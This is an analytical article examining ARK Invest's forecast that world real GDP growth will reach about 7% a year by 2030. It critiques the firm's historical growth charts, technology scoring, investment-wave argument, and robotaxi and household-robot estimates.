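# ARK Invest's forecast that world economic growth will rise to about 7% a year

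## ARK Invest and its growth claims up to 2023

ARK Invest, a US investment manager, forecasts that growth in the world's real GDP could rise from about 3% a year to 7% or more by 2030. It expects artificial intelligence (AI) and four other groups of technologies to drive the rise.

Cathie Wood founded ARK and is its chief executive and chief investment officer. Since 2017 the firm has published its main research conclusions in an annual report called *Big Ideas*. Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, is responsible for the macroeconomic part. He trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT, worked with Wood at the asset manager AllianceBernstein and joined ARK in 2014. In ARK's video about the 2026 edition, he called AI "the central dynamo" of the whole thesis.

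### The ideas behind the forecast

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Real GDP adjusts that value for price changes, so rising prices alone do not increase it. Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to an economy already enlarged by earlier growth. An economy growing at 3% a year is 23% larger after seven years and doubles in about 23. At 7% a year, it is 61% larger after seven years and doubles in about ten.

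Much of ARK's case comes from the economics of general purpose technologies, such as steam power or electricity, which firms use across the economy and which prompt further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995. ARK's white paper *Platforms Of Innovation* applies it to five groups of technologies that the firm calls innovation platforms: AI, robotics, energy storage (chiefly batteries), public blockchains (shared ledgers, such as Bitcoin's, that no single company controls) and multiomics (large-scale measurement of biological data). When progress in one of these technologies speeds up progress in another, ARK calls it convergence. In ARK's *Big Ideas 2022*, for instance, robotics, batteries and AI together bring down the cost of transport.

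ARK judges when a technology will be cheap enough for a mass market using Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936. Under this law, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the first unit costs C, unit number x costs C · x^(−b), where b is a constant, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, a battery that costs $100 now will cost $80 once makers have produced twice as many in total, $64 at four times as many and about $51 at eight times.

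Hetzner (2023), in *ARK's Cathie Wood predicts these innovations will soar 40% in value*, noted that Wood draws on the law so heavily that it has its own page on ARK's website. The law ties cost to output rather than time, so predicting when a price will be reached also requires an estimate of how fast output will grow, which depends on how strongly buyers respond as prices fall. ARK makes those estimates itself, and much of its forecasting depends on them.

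### What ARK sells

ARK sells funds that hold shares in the companies it expects to profit from these technologies. The best known are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like ordinary shares. ARK charges a yearly percentage of the money in its funds, so it earns more when the shares rise and when more people invest. In *The Equity Market Cap Associated with Technologically Enabled Innovation*, written when ARK managed $73 billion, ARK employees Leggi, Hartmann-Boyce and White (2021) expected the market value of innovative companies to grow exponentially, "as should ARK's capacity". Capacity is the amount of client money that an investment strategy can absorb.

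ARK's forecasts of that market value have grown. Winton (2019), in *Disruptive Innovation*, expected the five platforms to create more than $50 trillion of value within 10 to 15 years, from a base of less than $6 trillion. By November 2021 Leggi and colleagues expected more than $200 trillion by 2030. Later forecasts stayed near that level, at $210 trillion in *Big Ideas 2022*, $200 trillion in the 2023 edition and about $220 trillion in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024).

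ARK Invest (2024) expected the total value of the world's shares and public blockchains to rise from $117 trillion to $360 trillion in seven years, or 17% a year. It expected the innovation platforms' share of that total to grow from about a sixth to three-fifths. A year later, ARK expected their share to reach more than two-thirds, WealthBriefingAsia reported. Winton had put the long-run rise in US share prices at about 7% a year. At that rate, $117 trillion would grow to about $188 trillion in seven years, roughly half of ARK's forecast.

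A forecast of fast economic growth helps to close that gap. Share prices rest in the end on profits, and companies earn their profits from the economy's output. For *Big Ideas 2022*, ARK Invest estimated how widely people would adopt each technology, then the revenue and the cash flow, and then assumed that investors would accept a yield of about 5%, or pay $20 for each dollar of yearly cash flow. A market value of $210 trillion therefore needs about $10.5 trillion of cash flow a year. Hetzner cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that the whole world economy would pass $100 trillion in 2022. If it grew by 3% a year from there, the cash flow would take up about 8% of output in 2030; if it grew by 7%, about 6%. (These last sums are not ARK's, and they leave out inflation.)

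Faster growth makes ARK's market forecast easier to believe, but the forecast does not seem to have come from the growth figure. More than two years before it published the 7% figure, ARK was already predicting over $200 trillion.

The firm's record as an investor is mixed. Wood predicted the rise of the carmaker Tesla early and correctly. But in 2022 each of her eight ETFs lost between a third and two-thirds of its value, according to Hetzner, and Johnson (2024), in *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook*, counted ARK's funds among the poorest performers of the past decade. Wood blamed rising interest rates, which reduce what distant profits are worth today. That is a fair account of how such shares behave, and a fund's bad years are weak evidence about world GDP either way. However, ARK's commercial interest does justify a close look at how it arrives at its numbers.

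### The 2019 white paper

Winton's May 2019 paper was an early attempt to place ARK's technologies in economic history. He began with sixteen older technologies, from the steam engine (1780) to biotech (1994), and surveyed the academic literature to see how many historians accept each as a general purpose technology. Steam and electricity scored 10 out of 10. The internal combustion engine, computers and the internet scored 6, and railways scored 4.

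He then drew the same curve for every such technology's effect on productivity. For the first seven years, roughly one business cycle, the effect is negative, because firms are spending heavily and getting little back. Over the next two cycles it climbs steeply, and over the last two it fades. Electricity is his example of the early drag. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but left the old shafts and belts in place. The large gains came in the 1920s, after firms had built factories around electric power.

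Winton multiplied each curve by its technology's score and added the results to get a single line for the technological push behind the economy since 1780. To extend the line, he scored fourteen current technologies, this time by guessing what future historians would say. Neural networks (the software structures behind modern AI) and adaptive robots each got a 6, the same score as the internet. Blockchain got a 7, the highest of the fourteen, which is odd given the central place ARK gives AI today. The extended line peaks around 2028, then about nine years away, at three times the height of any earlier peak.

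How much of that crest comes from the evidence, and how much from the method? Winton's own table allows a check. Twelve of the fourteen new technologies have introduction dates between 2004 and 2015, and their scores add up to 45. The densest comparable cluster in the historical list, the telephone, the automobile and electricity between 1880 and 1894, adds up to 18. Since every technology follows the same curve, the twelve new ones peak nearly together and a towering wave follows automatically. Its height depends on how many technologies ARK chose to list and on scores that ARK awarded itself. Cloud computing, mobile devices and the "internet of things" each count separately, for example, though a later historian might fold all three into the internet. (The historical list has overlaps too, such as the combustion engine and the automobile.)

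Winton conceded that using a uniform curve was an obvious weakness, that economists struggle to measure how general purpose technologies affect productivity, and that some historians doubt the concept altogether. He called his comparisons intentionally crude. The vertical axis of his chart has only a plus and a minus sign, with no units, so the paper gives no rate of GDP growth. Its contribution was the argument that several general purpose technologies arrive at once and their effects add up.

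ARK has also estimated the effect of automation on US GDP. In an interview with Mauldin Economics, the firm said it started from a well-known study that found 47% of US jobs at risk from automation over 20 years, then used its own cost curves to estimate when each of some 700 occupations would be automated. It estimated that US GDP would be $40 trillion in 2035 instead of $28 trillion, or 43% higher. US GDP was about $18 trillion in 2015, so the lower figure implies growth of about 2.2% a year over 20 years and the higher one about 4%.

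### Wood's statements in 2022

In May 2022 Wood made a far bolder claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could understand the world and handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. She told an audience in St. Petersburg, Florida, that ARK believed AGI was six to 13 years away. According to St. Pete Catalyst's *Cathie Wood on AI, crypto, inflation and investment strategy* (2022), she said the idea was too new for that year's *Big Ideas*. The Deep Dive's *Another Wrong Call in the Making* (2022) reproduces her May 22 tweet, which said that within six to 12 years, breakthroughs in AGI could raise GDP growth from 3–5% a year to "30-50% per year".

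Wood then spoke to Bloomberg Television on June 8 at the UP.Summit, a transport conference co-hosted by a venture capital firm that she personally backs (ThinkAdvisor, *Ark's Cathie Wood Sees Huge Inventories as Evidence Inflation Will Ebb*, 2022). Bell (2022), in *ARK's Cathie Wood Sees 50% GDP Increase Over Next Decade*, reported a different version of the forecast, in which Wood expected AI to increase world GDP by 50% over ten years.

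If the 50% is total growth over the decade, the forecast is modest. It requires growth of only 4.1% a year, and ordinary growth of 3% a year would already add 34%. If Wood meant 50% on top of ordinary growth, the world economy would double in ten years, growing about 7.3% a year, which is very close to ARK's later forecasts. Bell paraphrased the figure rather than quoting it, so it is unclear from the article alone which Wood meant.

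Wood most likely meant neither, and a yearly rate became a ten-year total in the retelling. In a tweet 17 days earlier, she gave the same 50% as a yearly rate, and in both the tweet and the interview she tied the growth to AGI arriving in six to 12 years. She also admitted in the interview that her projection sounded implausible, which she would be unlikely to say of 4% growth a year.

On that reading, Wood's 2022 statement went far beyond the later 7% forecast, suggesting growth of 30% a year or more by about 2034. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year and asked whether it might happen by 2100. At 30% a year an economy grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade, and at 50% nearly 58-fold.

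Wood responded that ARK had heard such doubts before. She said that when the firm began studying Tesla closely in 2014 and 2015, a standard industry forecast put electric vehicle sales in 2022 at 250,000. Sales had already reached 4.8 million in 2021. The example shows that experts can badly underestimate a technology whose costs are falling. It is weaker support for a GDP forecast, because most people who buy an electric car would otherwise have bought a petrol one, so sales of electric cars can multiply while total output barely changes.

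### *Big Ideas 2023*

The 2023 edition, which ARK published on January 31, came closer to its later growth forecast. In it, ARK treated neural networks as the basis for all the other technologies. ARK thought AI could quadruple the productivity of knowledge workers by the end of the decade. It also wrote that energy storage and robotics "alone could add 30% to real GDP by 2030", and that AI could contribute far more than both.

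Hetzner's account of the edition gives this cumulative 30% for GDP but no annual growth rate. The conversion to an annual rate below is not ARK's. Seven years of growth at 3% make an economy 1.23 times as large. A further 30% makes it 1.6 times as large, which is equivalent to growth of about 6.9% a year. Over eight years, counting from the end of 2022, the rate is 6.4%. Either way, batteries and robots by themselves would have brought world growth close to 7%.

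AI would add to that growth. Had it only matched the other two, adding another 30% of the baseline, growth over the seven years would have averaged about 10%. The productivity claim implies even faster growth. If knowledge workers produce a third of the world's output, quadrupling what each of them produces would by itself double world GDP, provided all of it found buyers. ARK may have assumed slow adoption or limited demand, either of which would shrink the effect considerably. Still, the 7% average in ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth, And More* (2024) was, if anything, lower than the company's claims from the year before implied.

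## The 7% forecast of 2024 and its historical argument

ARK Invest first published the forecast in its present form in *Big Ideas 2024*, on January 31, 2024. ARK wrote that the world's real economic growth could rise from an average of 3% over the past 125 years to "more than 7% during the next 7 years". Robots would revive manufacturing, robotaxis would transform transport and AI would make knowledge workers more productive. ARK thought the combined effect could exceed that of the first and second industrial revolutions.

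Four weeks later, ARK explained the history behind the figure in a newsletter, *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth* (2024). It wrote that growth could average 7% over the current business cycle, a higher rate than in any year since 1950. ARK conceded that this looked outlandish but argued that it matched the jumps in growth that bursts of invention had produced over the past two thousand years.

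In 2023 ARK had already forecast that energy storage and robotics alone would add enough output to bring growth close to 7%. In the newsletter, ARK similarly wrote that adaptive robots and robotaxis could by themselves deliver almost all of the acceleration, while official statistics might miss much of what AI software, blockchains and multiomics contribute. On this account, AI would raise measured GDP mainly by driving cars and controlling robots.

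### Two thousand years of tenfold times

ARK expressed each era's growth as a tenfold time, the number of years an economy needs to grow to ten times its size. If the tenfold time is T years, the annual growth rate g satisfies (1 + g)^T = 10, so g = 10^(1/T) − 1. The last column of this table shows the growth rates this formula gives for ARK's figures.

| Period | Technologies that ARK credits | Tenfold time (years) | Growth per year |
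|---|---|---|---|
| First thousand years AD | Waterwheel, concrete | 16,500 | 0.014% |
| To 1500 | Plough for heavy soils | 1,600 | 0.14% |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution | Steam engine | 720 | 0.32% |
| Second industrial revolution | Combustion engine, telephone, electricity, railways | 150 | 1.5% |
| Late 20th and early 21st centuries | Integrated circuit, personal computer, internet | 65 | 3.6% |
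| ARK's forecast to 2030 | The five innovation platforms | about 30 | 8% |

The forecast in the bottom row comes out a little high because ARK rounded. At 7% a year the tenfold time is 34 years.

ARK set its forecast against a "consensus" in which the world economy takes nearly three times as long to grow tenfold, which implies growth of about 2.7% a year. It took this figure from the US Energy Information Administration's international energy outlook, which assumes a rate of GDP growth to project energy demand. ARK wrote that forecasters who expect such growth are implying that the world is entering a new version of the dark ages, but 2.7% is nearly two hundred times the growth rate that ARK's table gives for the first millennium.

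The newsletter also equates a tenfold rise in GDP with becoming "ten times wealthier", but output grows partly because there are more people to produce it. World population nearly tripled between 1950 and 2015, so a tenfold rise in output over that period made the average person between three and four times as rich. In the earliest periods, almost all growth in output came from population growth.

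### An axis that ends in 2050

ARK turned this history into a forecast by fitting a straight line through the points. The horizontal axis of its chart is the logarithm of the number of years left until 2050, and ARK tuned that scaling to get the best fit. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios. The years remaining fall from 1,000 to 100 between 1050 and 1950, and from 100 to 10 between 1950 and 2040, so the chart gives both periods the same width. A straight line therefore rises as much over the 90 years after 1950 as over the 900 years before.

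In the simplest case, the tenfold time shrinks in proportion to the time remaining. Growth in year t is then approximately

g(t) = c / (T* − t)

where T* is the end date and c is a constant. As t approaches T*, the denominator goes to zero and the growth rate goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate itself keeps rising until the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The data still determine how steep the line is, and constant growth would appear as a flat line. But any rising line on this axis reaches infinity in 2050, because ARK put 2050 into the axis.

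ARK acknowledged this, writing that the scaling is "doing a lot of the work" and that slight changes to the regression could shift the timing. The formula above illustrates how much the choice of T* affects growth, though it is not ARK's regression. The example assumes growth of 3.6% in 1985, near the middle of ARK's latest historical period. If T* is 2050, then c is 3.6 × 65 = 234, and growth in 2027 is 234/23, or about 10%. If T* is 2100, c is 414 and growth in 2027 is 414/73, or 5.7%.

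The curve that ends in 2050 also does not fit past growth. It gives growth of nearly 6% for 2010 and 7.5% for 2019, but ARK describes the whole era as one of 3% growth.

### The 2026 redrawing

The chart in ARK Invest's *ARK Big Ideas 2026* (2026) has a new end date, 2030. It plots growth rates of 0.037%, 0.14%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 3%, followed by ARK's forecast of 7.3%, against the number of years left until then. The simple formula gives growth of 68% in 2027 if it starts from 3% in 1962, the midpoint of the past 125 years, and reaches infinity in 2030. ARK does not forecast growth anywhere near that rate, so its 7.3% must come from something other than such a curve.

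ARK Invest now supports the chart by arguing that growth has risen in steps. In the video *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, Wood said that world growth averaged 0.6% a year for the 400 years to 1900 and 3% for the 125 years since. She attributed this fivefold increase to the railways, the telephone, electricity and the internal combustion engine. She thought a further increase of two and a half times was conservative, with five innovation platforms developing at once. In *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, Winton likewise called the change "consistent with history".

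However, ARK has given two conflicting accounts of this history. In the 2024 newsletter, growth more than doubles, from 1.5% to 3.6%, when chips, personal computers and the internet arrive. The 2026 version replaces that increase with a single average of 3% since 1900. If the later version is right, computers and the internet did not lift world growth above its existing average, which is a reason to doubt that the technologies that build on them will. If the earlier version is right, computers did raise growth, but it has since fallen from 3.6%.

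Long averages also make a slow climb look like a sudden jump. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004) puts GDP growth in Britain, which led the first industrial revolution, at 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. Growth then slowed to 2.1%, and to 1.4% in 1899–1913, even as electricity and the car were spreading. The earlier rise of 1.8 percentage points took most of a century in the leading economy, while ARK expects a larger rise across the whole world within a few years.

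Wood also chose the largest step on the chart as her precedent. Growth only roughly doubled in each of the two earlier steps. Her choice of step matters less than the timing, since doubling 3% growth would still give 6%, close to the 7% forecast.

### The case for accelerating growth, and its critics

The idea that growth accelerates over the long run predates ARK and has serious research behind it. ARK takes part of its historical data from the economist Brad DeLong's *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). Its 2026 slide also credits Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which David Roodman and Tom Davidson both studied the idea.

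The theory starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. The economist Michael Kremer developed the argument in 1993. A larger population contains more inventors, their inventions raise output, and for most of history the extra output fed more people, who invented more in turn. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so that g = aY, where Y is output and a is a constant, then output follows Y = 1/(a(T* − t)) and growth follows g = 1/(T* − t), which is the hyperbola again.

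In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted a model of this type, with random shocks added, to about 12,000 years of world output. In his median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047, close to the end date on the axis of ARK's 2024 chart, though he did not take the infinity literally.

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth addressed the problem that growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating long ago. From the late nineteenth century, richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. He argued that AI could restore the feedback between output and research, because output would pay for more computers, which would do research that raised output.

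Some recent work supports part of that mechanism. Baily and Kane (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", meaning something that makes research more efficient. They expect its adoption to make labour productivity grow faster, but that is consistent with world growth of either 3.5% or 7%.

Critics first question the data. Nobody recorded world output in the year 1000, and DeLong inferred early incomes partly from population growth, so a link between population and output is built into his series. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the early estimates are too unreliable to distinguish a continuous acceleration from a one-off change such as the industrial revolution. The recent data are much better, but they fit the hyperbola badly. If growth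 were hyperbolic, it would have been fastest in the past half-century, but world growth has slowed since the 1960s.

This research makes it reasonable to consider a large jump in growth at some point this century, but it offers little support for one by 2030. Its mechanism also differs from ARK's. Davidson's loop needs AI that does research, while ARK's newsletter relies on robotaxis and robots, which may save a great deal of labour without producing new ideas.

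### Scores from GPT-4

*Big Ideas 2024* contains a new version of Winton's 2019 chart of technological waves. The scoring had previously drawn on historians' opinions, but ARK now used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. ARK says it prompted GPT-4 to survey general purpose technologies using a published set of criteria, then to score the impact of each one. Academic studies had directly measured the economic effect of some technologies, and ARK used those measurements to convert all the scores into percentage points, including those for technologies nobody had measured. As in 2019, it then gave every technology the same curve over time.

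Unlike the 2019 chart, this one has units. The vertical axis runs up to 18 and measures yearly percentage points of GDP growth and consumer surplus combined. Consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out, is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Because ARK adds the two, the chart does not show how much faster GDP itself would grow.

A more serious problem with the conversion is that ARK calibrated its scale on successes, because economists measure the effects of technologies that turned out to matter. It then applied the scale to fourteen technologies whose effects lie mostly in the future. GPT-4's score for smart contracts (agreements that run automatically on a blockchain) reflects what people, including promoters, had written about them, which can't establish what they will do for the economy of 2030. ARK also still double counts, as it did in 2019, by listing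 cryptocurrencies, smart contracts and digital wallets separately. However, it added entries such as the bicycle to the historical list too.

ARK concluded from this modelling, in its white paper *Platforms Of Innovation*, that by the end of the decade the yearly impact of today's technologies would be roughly double that of the technologies behind the second industrial revolution, as Forrester (2024) reported in *Study*. The growth this implies depends on which of ARK's histories one uses. In the newsletter, growth rose by about 1.2 percentage points with the second industrial revolution, and adding twice that to 3% gives about 5.5%. In Wood's version it rose by 2.4 points, and the same sum gives 7.8%. Both sums treat "impact" as GDP growth alone, which may be too generous to ARK.

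### Eighty years of steam in seven

Another chart in the 2024 report compares how much different technologies add to GDP in total. It covers the steam engine in Britain from 1830 to 1910, and AI, adaptive robots and autonomous vehicles from 2023 to 2030. The figures for the last three are ARK's own estimates, and the one for AI includes consumer surplus.

ARK cites "Crafts 2004" among its sources. In its newsletter, ARK identifies this as *Globalisation and Economic Growth*, an article about trade, capital flows and income differences between countries. Crafts published his estimates for steam in a separate article on steam that year.

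His method, growth accounting, divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. For steam he added up two effects: workers had more steam equipment to use, and steam power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain was using about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds 0.05% a year to growth.

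Crafts found that steam, including stationary engines, railways and steamships, added 0.20% a year to the growth of output per worker in 1830–50, 0.41% in 1850–70 and 0.31% in 1870–1910. These rates compound to about 28% over the eighty years. His 2003 working paper, which left out steamships, implies about 22%. The true figure may be higher, because Crafts did not count the gains that steam made possible in other industries, which he thought could have been important after 1850.

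Seven years of growth at 7% instead of 3% would make the world economy about 31% larger, slightly more than the 28% that steam added in Britain over eighty years. To add 28% in seven years, the new technologies would have to add about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, nearly nine times what steam added in its best two decades.

ARK's choice of dates also favours the comparison. Its count for AI begins in 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but its count for steam begins in 1830, 61 years after James Watt patented his improved engine, and so skips the decades in which steam contributed almost nothing. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and until 1830 steam supplied no more power than water wheels did. Steam became cheap enough to spread widely only with high-pressure engines, which cut coal use to 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the middle of the 19th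 century.

ARK's wave chart cannot justify the compression, because ARK drew it on the assumption that all technologies spread at the same speed. *Big Ideas 2024* also shows how quickly expectations of AI have changed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for a general AI system fell from 80 years, before GPT-3, to eight, after the launch of GPT-4. But that is a forecast of when someone will build such a system, and firms would still need time to put it to use.

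Crafts provides better support for ARK. Steam took about 80 years to have a large effect on productivity and electricity took about 40, and he judged that information technology had worked faster still. It added about 0.7 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth in 1974–90 and 1.8 points in 1996–2001, both well above steam's largest contribution. He also pointed out that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

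So it is reasonable to expect AI to spread much faster than steam did. But the 1.8 points came in the leading economy, decades after businesses first bought computers, and they are less than half of the four points that ARK's forecast requires worldwide. Software can reach a billion people without new factories, but most of ARK's forecast depends on robots and robotaxis, which have to be manufactured one at a time, as steam engines were.

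## The 7.3% forecast of 2025 and 2026 and its economic assumptions

In January 2025, ARK's newsletter *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright's Law's Cost Curve, & More* (Korus 2025) forecast that world GDP would grow from $127 trillion in 2024 to more than $190 trillion by 2030, in constant 2024 dollars. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected it to reach $150 trillion. ARK's forecast implies average growth of about 7% a year over the six years, compared with 2.8% for the IMF's.

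The historical chart in *Big Ideas 2026* ends with a more exact figure, 7.3%, next to an IMF forecast of 3.1%. ARK may have used this figure a year earlier, because six years of growth at 7.3% would turn $127 trillion into $194 trillion. Neither the newsletter nor the macroeconomic chapter of the 2026 report shows a calculation of the 7.3% figure.

The newsletter does explain how AI could speed up growth. Normally each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, because there are only so many workers to operate the machines. If AI becomes a "near-perfect substitute for labor", as ARK thinks likely, that limit weakens, and companies can keep putting profits into machines that earn more profits. ARK's example is the Cybercab, Tesla's planned robotaxi. It would carry passengers eight times as far as an ordinary car that costs at least as much to build, and Tesla would spend the profits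 on more Cybercabs instead of paying them to shareholders.

That loop can continue only while there are more passengers to carry. In ARK Invest's overview of the 2026 report, Wood said that 24 million robotaxis could cover every urban mile driven in the United States. Americans buy about 15 million new vehicles a year, and at that pace carmakers could supply all 24 million in under two years. After that, Tesla would have to use its profits for something else or expand in other countries.

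### What the 7% refers to

ARK has changed the definition of its target several times. In January 2024 it forecast average growth of 7% for the seven years to 2030. Two years later Winton forecast an average of more than 7% for "the latter half of this decade". Wood, presenting the same report, expected growth to move towards 7% or more "by 2030", which is a rate at the end of the period rather than an average. ARK tells fund investors on its website that growth could accelerate to between 7% and 8% "over the next decade".

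The table converts each version into world GDP in 2030. Apart from ARK's own $190 trillion and the IMF's forecast, the amounts are not ARK's. They use a rate of 7%, start from $127 trillion in 2024 and assume 3% growth in 2025. Where ARK gives only a final rate, growth rises towards it in equal yearly steps. (The first row starts a year earlier, from about $123 trillion in 2023.)

| Version | Meaning of the target | World GDP in 2030, trillions of 2024 dollars |
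|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Average for 2024–30 | 198 |
| January 2025 | Level of GDP in 2030 | More than 190 |
| Winton, 2026 | Average for 2026–30 | 183 |
| Wood, 2026 | Rate reached in 2030 | 170 |
| Fund website | Rate reached by 2035 | 161 |
| IMF, for comparison | | 150 |

The wording on the fund website is vague and could mean a ten-year average, which would match Winton's version. Even without that row, the versions differ by $28 trillion, more than the $23 trillion of growth that the IMF expects over the period. An average is also much harder to achieve than the same rate in the final year alone. If growth rises evenly from 3% in 2025, it has to reach nearly 10% in 2030 to average 7% over the five years.

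### The investment wave

ARK's argument in 2026 begins with capital spending. Wood said that investment in railways rose to 5–6% of GDP in the 1800s, and investment in cars to 3–4% in the early 1900s. The technology and telecoms boom of the late 1990s was about as large as the car boom, and she thought the present wave of investment had already matched both. She expected it to reach 12% of GDP. Annual spending on data centres alone would rise from about $500 billion to $1.4 trillion by 2030.

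Wood did not specify whether the 12% was a share of US or world GDP. In the accompanying chart, ARK Invest measures the historical waves against US GDP but data centres and robotaxis against the world's. If she meant world GDP, the 12% comes to $18 trillion a year on the IMF's forecast for 2030, and data centres would supply less than a tenth of it. If she meant US GDP, which is about $30 trillion now, it is closer to $4 trillion. The new wave would look larger against the US economy alone, so the mixed measures do not exaggerate it. But the railways are a poor precedent for growth across the world, since 6% of US GDP was a much smaller share of world output.

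Investment spending raises the growth rate only while its share of the economy is rising. If the share climbs from 3.5% to 12% in five years and the rest of the economy grows at the IMF's 3.1% a year, total output grows by about 5% a year, 1.9 percentage points faster than the rest. ARK also estimates that investment alone could add 1.9 points. The match may be a coincidence, because the Japanese edition of *Big Ideas 2026* applies ARK's figure to the next ten years, and over ten years the same climb would add only about one point a year.

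This simple sum also assumes that none of the new spending displaces other spending. Winton argues that large technology companies would otherwise have held the money as cash. Even so, a company that builds a data centre uses electricians and turbines that others may have wanted, and to that extent total output does not rise. The direct boost to growth ends once the share levels off at 12%, and if spending then falls, it reduces growth.

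There is good evidence that a large investment wave is under way. A chart by the asset manager Vanguard shows that AI investment rose by a total of about 1.1 percentage points of GDP over the first three to four years of the cycle. That rise was generally steeper than in four earlier investment cycles and faster than Vanguard had forecast in December 2025. But the wave ARK forecasts would have to grow by another 8.5 points, from 3.5% to 12%, which is nearly eight times the rise in Vanguard's chart.

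### Four channels, one of them with a number

Investment is the first of four ways ARK expects new technologies to raise growth. The second is a higher return on capital, because the new equipment produces more than whatever the money would otherwise have bought. Third, people start to pay for services that they now perform themselves. Fourth, they can use the time this frees for something else.

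Robotaxis illustrate all four. Companies buy the vehicles, each vehicle does the work of eight, households pay for rides instead of driving, and passengers can work or relax on the way. Winton estimated that unpaid driving in the United States would cost more than $4 trillion a year at ordinary wages. GDP excludes that value, but it would include whatever passengers paid for robotaxi rides, which would be less than the full amount.

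However, households already pay for their cars, fuel and insurance, and GDP already includes those payments. In its January 2025 newsletter, ARK expected robotaxi fares to compete with the cost per mile of owning a car. A family that gives up its car and travels as far as before would then spend about the same on transport, so little or none of the $4 trillion would be additional spending. The economy would still gain, because a much smaller fleet could provide the same travel, freeing carmakers' workers and factories for other uses. But that gain comes through a shrinking car market, which Wood expects, and other industries would take time to absorb those workers and factories.

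The fourth channel depends on what passengers do. Winton said they could work at their full wage or watch Netflix, "which they'll likely do".

ARK's forecast of 7.3% exceeds the IMF's 3.1% by 4.2 percentage points. Investment accounts for 1.9 points, or 45%, of the difference. ARK attributes the other 2.3 points to better returns on the new capital and to further innovations that start to affect growth, but its macroeconomic chapter does not break this figure down by channel or by the five innovation platforms.

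By a rough calculation, if the investment wave averaged about 8% of GDP on its way to 12%, and its returns supplied all of the missing 2.3 percentage points of growth, every $100 invested would have to raise yearly output by nearly $30, before allowing for equipment that wears out. Some AI projects may well return that much, but ARK's forecast would require it as the average across trillions of dollars of data centres, vehicles and software.

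### A robot in every home

ARK gives a fuller calculation for a humanoid robot in an American home. It values the labour of maintaining an average home at about $68,000 a year. Owners pay only $2,600 of this to cleaners, electricians and other workers. The remaining $65,000 is their own unpaid work, valued at average wages. ARK then estimates how much would count toward GDP each year once the household had a robot.

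| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Yearly share of the robot's purchase price | 20,000 |
| Running costs for work that replaces paid services | 3,600 |
| The owner's freed time, half of it spent in paid work | 31,000 |
| Running costs for chores that nobody did before | 7,100 |
| Total | about 62,000 |

The first item spreads a price of about $100,000 over a five-year life. ARK assumes that people value their unpaid time at half the average wage. It also applies a 25% discount rate, so a buyer values a $125 benefit next year at $100 today. Both assumptions reduce what a household would pay, so ARK has not taken the full $65,000 as the robot's price.

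ARK calculates that a robot in each of the 90 million owner-occupied homes in the United States would raise US GDP by about $6 trillion, or 20%. If robots reached 80% of households over five years, US growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. The arithmetic is roughly right. Robots in 80% of the owner-occupied homes, or 72 million robots, would add about $4.3 trillion after subtracting the $2,600 per home that GDP already counts. That is 14% of US GDP, or 2.7 percentage points a year for five years.

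Half of the $62,000, though, comes from the owner's extra paid work. At $36 an hour, roughly the average US wage, earning that $31,000 would take about 860 hours a year, or 16 to 17 hours a week for every household with a robot. Many homeowners are retired or already work full time, and employers would have to want all those extra hours just as robots and AI were taking over other tasks. Yet ARK's own analyst Akaash TK (2026) wrote in *Robotics* that as productivity rose in the second half of the twentieth century, people "produced more while working fewer hours". If owners take all of their freed time as leisure, the boost to US growth falls from 2.7 percentage points to about 1.3.

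The $20,000 is an estimate of what buyers would be willing to pay, but GDP counts the price they actually pay, which competition can push much lower. 1X already rents out a household robot for $499 a month, or about $6,000 a year, Fortune (2026) reported, and Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. At a price of $6,000 a year, and with no extra paid work, the boost to US growth is about 0.7 percentage points. That estimate may be too low, since a robot that could do nearly all the housework would be worth much more than the one 1X rents out today. But several companies are trying to build such a robot, and buyers would pay $20,000 only if no competitor offered one for less.

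Measuring real GDP does not remove this problem. Statisticians adjust for falling prices, but they weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so sales of a very cheap robot can multiply without adding much to the total.

ARK has estimated a far wider gap between price and value in software. Downing and Soja (2026), in *AI Productivity*, estimated that ChatGPT saves an American knowledge worker 50 minutes a day, worth $47. Over 21 working days, that comes to nearly $1,000 worth of time for a $20 monthly subscription. GDP includes the value above $20 only if workers use the saved time to produce something their employers can sell.

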